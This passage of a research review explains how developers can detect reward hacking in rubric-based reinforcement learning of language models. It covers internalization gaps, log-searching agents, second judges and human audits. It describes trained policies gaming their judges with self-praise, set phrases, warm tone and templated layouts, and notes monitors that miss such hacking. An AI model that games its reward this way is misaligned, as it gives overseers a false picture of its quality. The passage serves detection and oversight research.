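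### A criterion that isn't there

None of these methods helps a judge penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality can become the bottleneck, especially when the generator leaves out intermediate evidence or reasoning that a good answer needs. Kawabata and Sugawara's judge can discard a misleading rubric, but must then choose without one. Rubric-ARM can learn to write the missing criterion, but only if the preference labels reflect it. If the annotators didn't notice an invented drug interaction, for example, their labels won't train either model to look for one.

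In the earlier example, the incomplete rubric favors answer A, which invents such an interaction, over the better answer B. The error-prone judge described there would score A above B in about 60% of groups, while a perfect judge would do so in all of them.

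## How can one tell during training that the reward has stopped tracking quality?

The training reward alone can't show when it has stopped tracking quality, because it usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. A developer has to score the same answers a second way and watch for the two measures to move in opposite directions. A stronger judge using the same rubric can reveal the training judge's errors, but finding a gap in the rubric requires a human reader or a comparison made without the rubric. Two other checks, which take fewer resources, use the policy's probabilities and its training logs. In small experiments, both came close to identifying the step where the reward stopped tracking quality, but they did so with the benefit of hindsight.

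### A rising reward proves little

In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. The reference panel's score also peaked near the end with the strong judge, but it peaked around step 250 of 475 with the weak judge in medicine.

In a more extreme case, *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Between steps 400 and 600, the policy earned an average of 98% of the available reward. By then, its HealthBench-Hard score from a stronger judge was falling, after peaking at 31% around step 240.

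Moya and colleagues proved that, with right-or-wrong checkers, one can't in general tell from the training record alone whether the reward has stopped tracking quality. A useful check therefore needs information that the reward doesn't contain.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. It relies on a model satisfying a rubric much better when it can read the criteria. On medical prompts, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B earned 25% of the panel's points without seeing the criteria and 75% when the researchers put them in its instructions. During training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 38% without seeing the criteria.

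The self-internalization gap measures how close the policy's ordinary behavior has come to its behavior with the rubric in view:

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric present.
3. They calculate it again for the same answer with only the prompt present.
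4. They subtract the first figure from the second and average the results.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $C_i$ its rubric, $o_{ij}$ the $j$-th answer written with the rubric, and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token. Here $N$ is 300 and $K$ is 10. The gap is normally negative, since answers written from a rubric are more probable when the rubric is there. Suppose the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is only 74% as probable without the rubric. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, the figure rises to 90%.

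While the gap is closing, the policy is learning to do without seeing the criteria what it would do if it could read them. If the gap stops closing but the reward keeps rising, the extra reward probably comes from something else.

Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it levelled off or widened partway through. In medical runs with the weak judge, for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel scored the checkpoint with the smallest gap at most 0.13 points below the best one. It scored the checkpoint with the highest training reward 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

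The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but the panel's score for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed within 1.5 points from step 200 to step 400, so many stopping points would have done nearly as well. A developer mid-run also sees only that the curve has dipped and has to guess whether it will recover.

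Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out two trivial explanations for the closing gap. In medicine, the panel's score for answers written with the rubric stayed between 75% and 83%, so the gap did not close because those answers got worse. Nor did it close because training makes answers longer and more formulaic, since answers lengthened most with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because the answers it uses as a target come from the same rubric. The acidosis rubric has no penalty for an invented drug interaction, so an answer written from that rubric may contain one, and a policy that learns to write such answers will close the gap. This seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept closing to the end although judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues report both results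 but don't connect them. A criterion that requires something false is a little less of a problem, because the instructions tell the policy to stay truthful in that case.

The check takes little extra compute. Each training step produced about 2,000 answers, judging by the size of the dataset and the length of the run. Sampling 3,000 more every 25 steps therefore adds about 6% to the number of answers generated, plus the time to calculate the probabilities.

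### Searching the training logs

A policy that exploits its judge often leaves traces in its answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a language-model agent can find them. The researchers planted a known bias in each judge, so they could compare the agent's estimate of when hacking began with a reference onset.

The agent reads the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores, but not the clean score or any hint about the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones and guesses at a suspicious feature. It then writes Python code to count that feature at different steps, and narrows the search to the steps where the count rises. Finally, it reports a step and the evidence for it, or reports no alert if none of its guesses holds up.

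The researchers scored each estimate $t$ in two ways. One is its distance from the reference step. The other is its distance from the range $[L, U]$ of onsets that different thresholds would give:

$$d = \max(L - t,\; 0,\; t - U)$$

The table compares the agent with two alternatives that use the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Qwen instead of Claude. The other is a fixed monitor that can't choose what to read. It gets three answers, with the policy's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

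| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medicine, particular phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | no alert |
| Medicine, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | no alert |
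| Medicine, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | no alert |

The detection agent's estimates fell inside the range in four of the six runs and were 5 or 6 steps early in the other two. The fixed monitor missed half the runs, and giving it the scores as well didn't help. A search cost about 5 cents.

All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often false alarms occur on healthy runs. The researchers also had two runs in which the planted feature never spread, which would have been a natural test for this. Some alerts on the hacked runs came far too early. Claude Code with one of Anthropic's Haiku models placed the start of the medical self-praise at step 158, about 300 steps before the reference onset.

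An alert can also get the timing right but misdescribe the problem. A version of the agent built on a different Qwen model put the onset of medical self-praise at step 459, one step off, but described the problem as a formatting template. Alerts are therefore better used to choose which answers to read than to diagnose what went wrong.

The bigger limitation is that the agent searched the logs of finished runs. It could compare step 80 with step 400, when the feature was widespread, but an agent watching a live run at step 100 could not make that comparison. Nobody measured how much later an agent would detect the feature in a live run. The planted features were also mostly visible patterns of wording or layout. The near misses that earned false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs have no telltale phrase, so finding them means checking answers against criteria one at a time.

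### Length, variety and extreme scores

Some signals take almost no extra work to collect because training already produces the data. Answer length is the obvious one, but it is weak evidence of the cause because answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs grew much longer with both judges.

A loss of variety is another warning. Late in the *Rubric Dropout* runs without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science prompts every answer hit the length limit. The policy's entropy, which is higher when it spreads its probability over more possible next words, was 0.295 in that science run, compared with 0.347 in a run that degraded less. Entropy often falls during successful training too, so a low value is a reason to read some answers rather than stop training.

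Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, use the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99. They trained models in rounds, with each round's policy writing the rubrics for the next. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the share was 9.6% in the first round, 5.4% in the second and 19.5% in the third. In the fourth round, the average score on research and search tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, training broke down entirely. They propose stopping when the share $P_n$ in round $n$ satisfies

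$$P_n > \max(0.15,\; 2P_{n-1})$$

This rule would have stopped the run at the third round, before the collapse. But the threshold appears to come from the same experiments used to illustrate it. Extreme scores can also increase because a better policy fully satisfies more rubrics. The signal makes most sense where Mei and colleagues used it, in a loop where a distorted policy writes the next set of rubrics.

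### A judge from another family

The more direct check is to have a stronger judge score a sample of answers with the same rubrics. Goel and colleagues chose their checkpoint this way. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy's answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72% while the score Claude gave fell from its peak, and the gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the score Claude gave had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

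The researchers check whether the two judges' scores move in the same direction. They don't interpret the size of the difference between the scores, because one judge may simply be more lenient. If a judge's error rates are the same for every criterion and answer, they only shift its average scores and shrink the differences between those averages. Two such judges may disagree by a lot, and their disagreement may grow as answers improve, but their average scores must rise and fall together as long as both judges are better than chance. When one average rises and the other falls, at least one judge's errors have changed with the policy, or the policy is improving on some criteria and getting worse on others that the judges handle differently.

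The curves don't show which judge is wrong. The stronger judge is more likely to be right, and examining the disputed criteria can help show which one is. In *Rubric Dropout*, almost all the disagreements were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected. The reverse never made up more than 3.1% of all criteria.

Chance can also produce a dip. Suppose the change in an answer's score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 25 points. With 300 prompts, the average change has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{300}$, or 1.4 points. The panel's score in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run fell by only 1.9 points over 200 steps, so a single low reading would have been weak evidence of a real decline. A drop that continues over several checkpoints, or one measured on 1,000 prompts, is much stronger evidence.

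At the prices listed in *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. Scoring 300 answers with Sonnet costs about $7 if it reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each answer. That is affordable every 25 training steps, but using Sonnet to score every training answer is not.

A second judge with the same rubric will still miss errors that both judges make, and it won't penalize faults the rubric doesn't mention. It also has to stay the same throughout the run, because a change of judge could look like a change in the policy. In Qin and colleagues' test, changing only the checking model moved the exploitation rate from 33% to 76%.

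### Comparisons without the rubric

A judge that doesn't see the rubric can help find what it leaves out by comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to make this comparison throughout training. In all four runs, the policy kept winning on completeness, but its win rates on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety dropped below 50%. The declines were steeper in the runs trained with the weak judge. The policy did best in the science run with the strong judge, but even there it won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons.

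A comparison judge's result can reflect its instructions as much as the answers, particularly when one answer is three times as long as the other. Comparing only answers of similar length would help, but few such pairs may remain late in a run. A count of false claims is easier to interpret, and it should be reported both per answer and as a share of all claims. Another model usually has to find and check the claims, so someone should verify a sample by hand.

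### What people can add

People can judge the answers directly, without relying on a model's idea of quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests a procedure based on how its agent succeeded. The auditor looks for a candidate shortcut, counts how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then closely reads answers from around the point where it becomes common. A convincing report shows that the shortcut was rare before that point, rose sharply, and continued to earn reward afterward. An auditor who reads only the latest answers will notice the shortcut only once it is obvious, possibly hundreds of steps after it began.

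People can recognize a shortcut fairly consistently once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers rated a named shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 answers, without knowing the answers' scores or training steps. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and at least four agreed on 84%. Spotting an unknown shortcut is harder, and the exercise didn't test it.

A small audit will probably find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 10% of answers have a certain fault, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If 2% have it, the chance is 45%. To find missing criteria, readers should probably note what is wrong with an answer before they see its rubric, because they may otherwise look mainly for the faults it already covers.

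### A schedule for one run

The following schedule combines these methods for a run of about 450 steps. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the intervals are rough guesses based on how quickly quality declined in the experiments.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before training | How often the training judge and an outside judge agree on the starting model's answers to 300 reserved prompts; the length of those answers and their false claims |
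| Every step | Training reward, answer length, entropy, share of rewards near 0 or 1 |
| Every 25 steps | Self-internalization gap; both judges' scores on the reserved prompts |
| Every 100 steps | Comparison with the starting model without the rubric; false claims; a human reading of 30 answers |
| After a warning | A search of the logs; a human reading of answers on which the judges disagree |

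The developer should save every checkpoint that gets a full set of measurements, because the best one will be clear only later. They should then test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the checkpoint's quality.

The next table gives the likely explanation for each pattern while the training judge's score is still rising.

| Outside judge, same rubric | Self-internalization gap | Comparison without the rubric | Likely explanation |
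|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Closes | Policy wins more often | Real improvement |
| Levels off or falls | Stops closing | Policy wins no more often, or less | Judge error |
| Rises | Closes | Policy wins less often | A missing or wrong criterion, or a comparison judge that dislikes long answers |
| Levels off or falls | Either | Policy wins more often | An outside judge that misapplies the rubric, or improvement that the rubric doesn't measure |
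| Rises | Closes | Policy wins more often, but people disagree | An error that the models share |

Judge error calls for an earlier checkpoint and a better judge, while a missing criterion calls for a new rubric. Developers who expect to notice problems late can also use the method from *Rubric Dropout*, which randomly leaves out 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step so that no single shortcut always earns reward. With half the criteria left out, Claude's average score for the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% without dropout, and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2%. The best scores during training differed much less between the two methods, so dropout mainly helps developers who train past the peak. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 without it.

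Judge error and a faulty rubric can also occur together. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell, the gap stopped closing, and the policy did badly in comparisons without the rubric. This pattern matches judge error in the table, but using the strong judge with the same rubrics removed only part of the decline in those comparisons. A developer who saw this pattern would have to replace the judge and then repeat the comparison to find out whether the rubric was also at fault.
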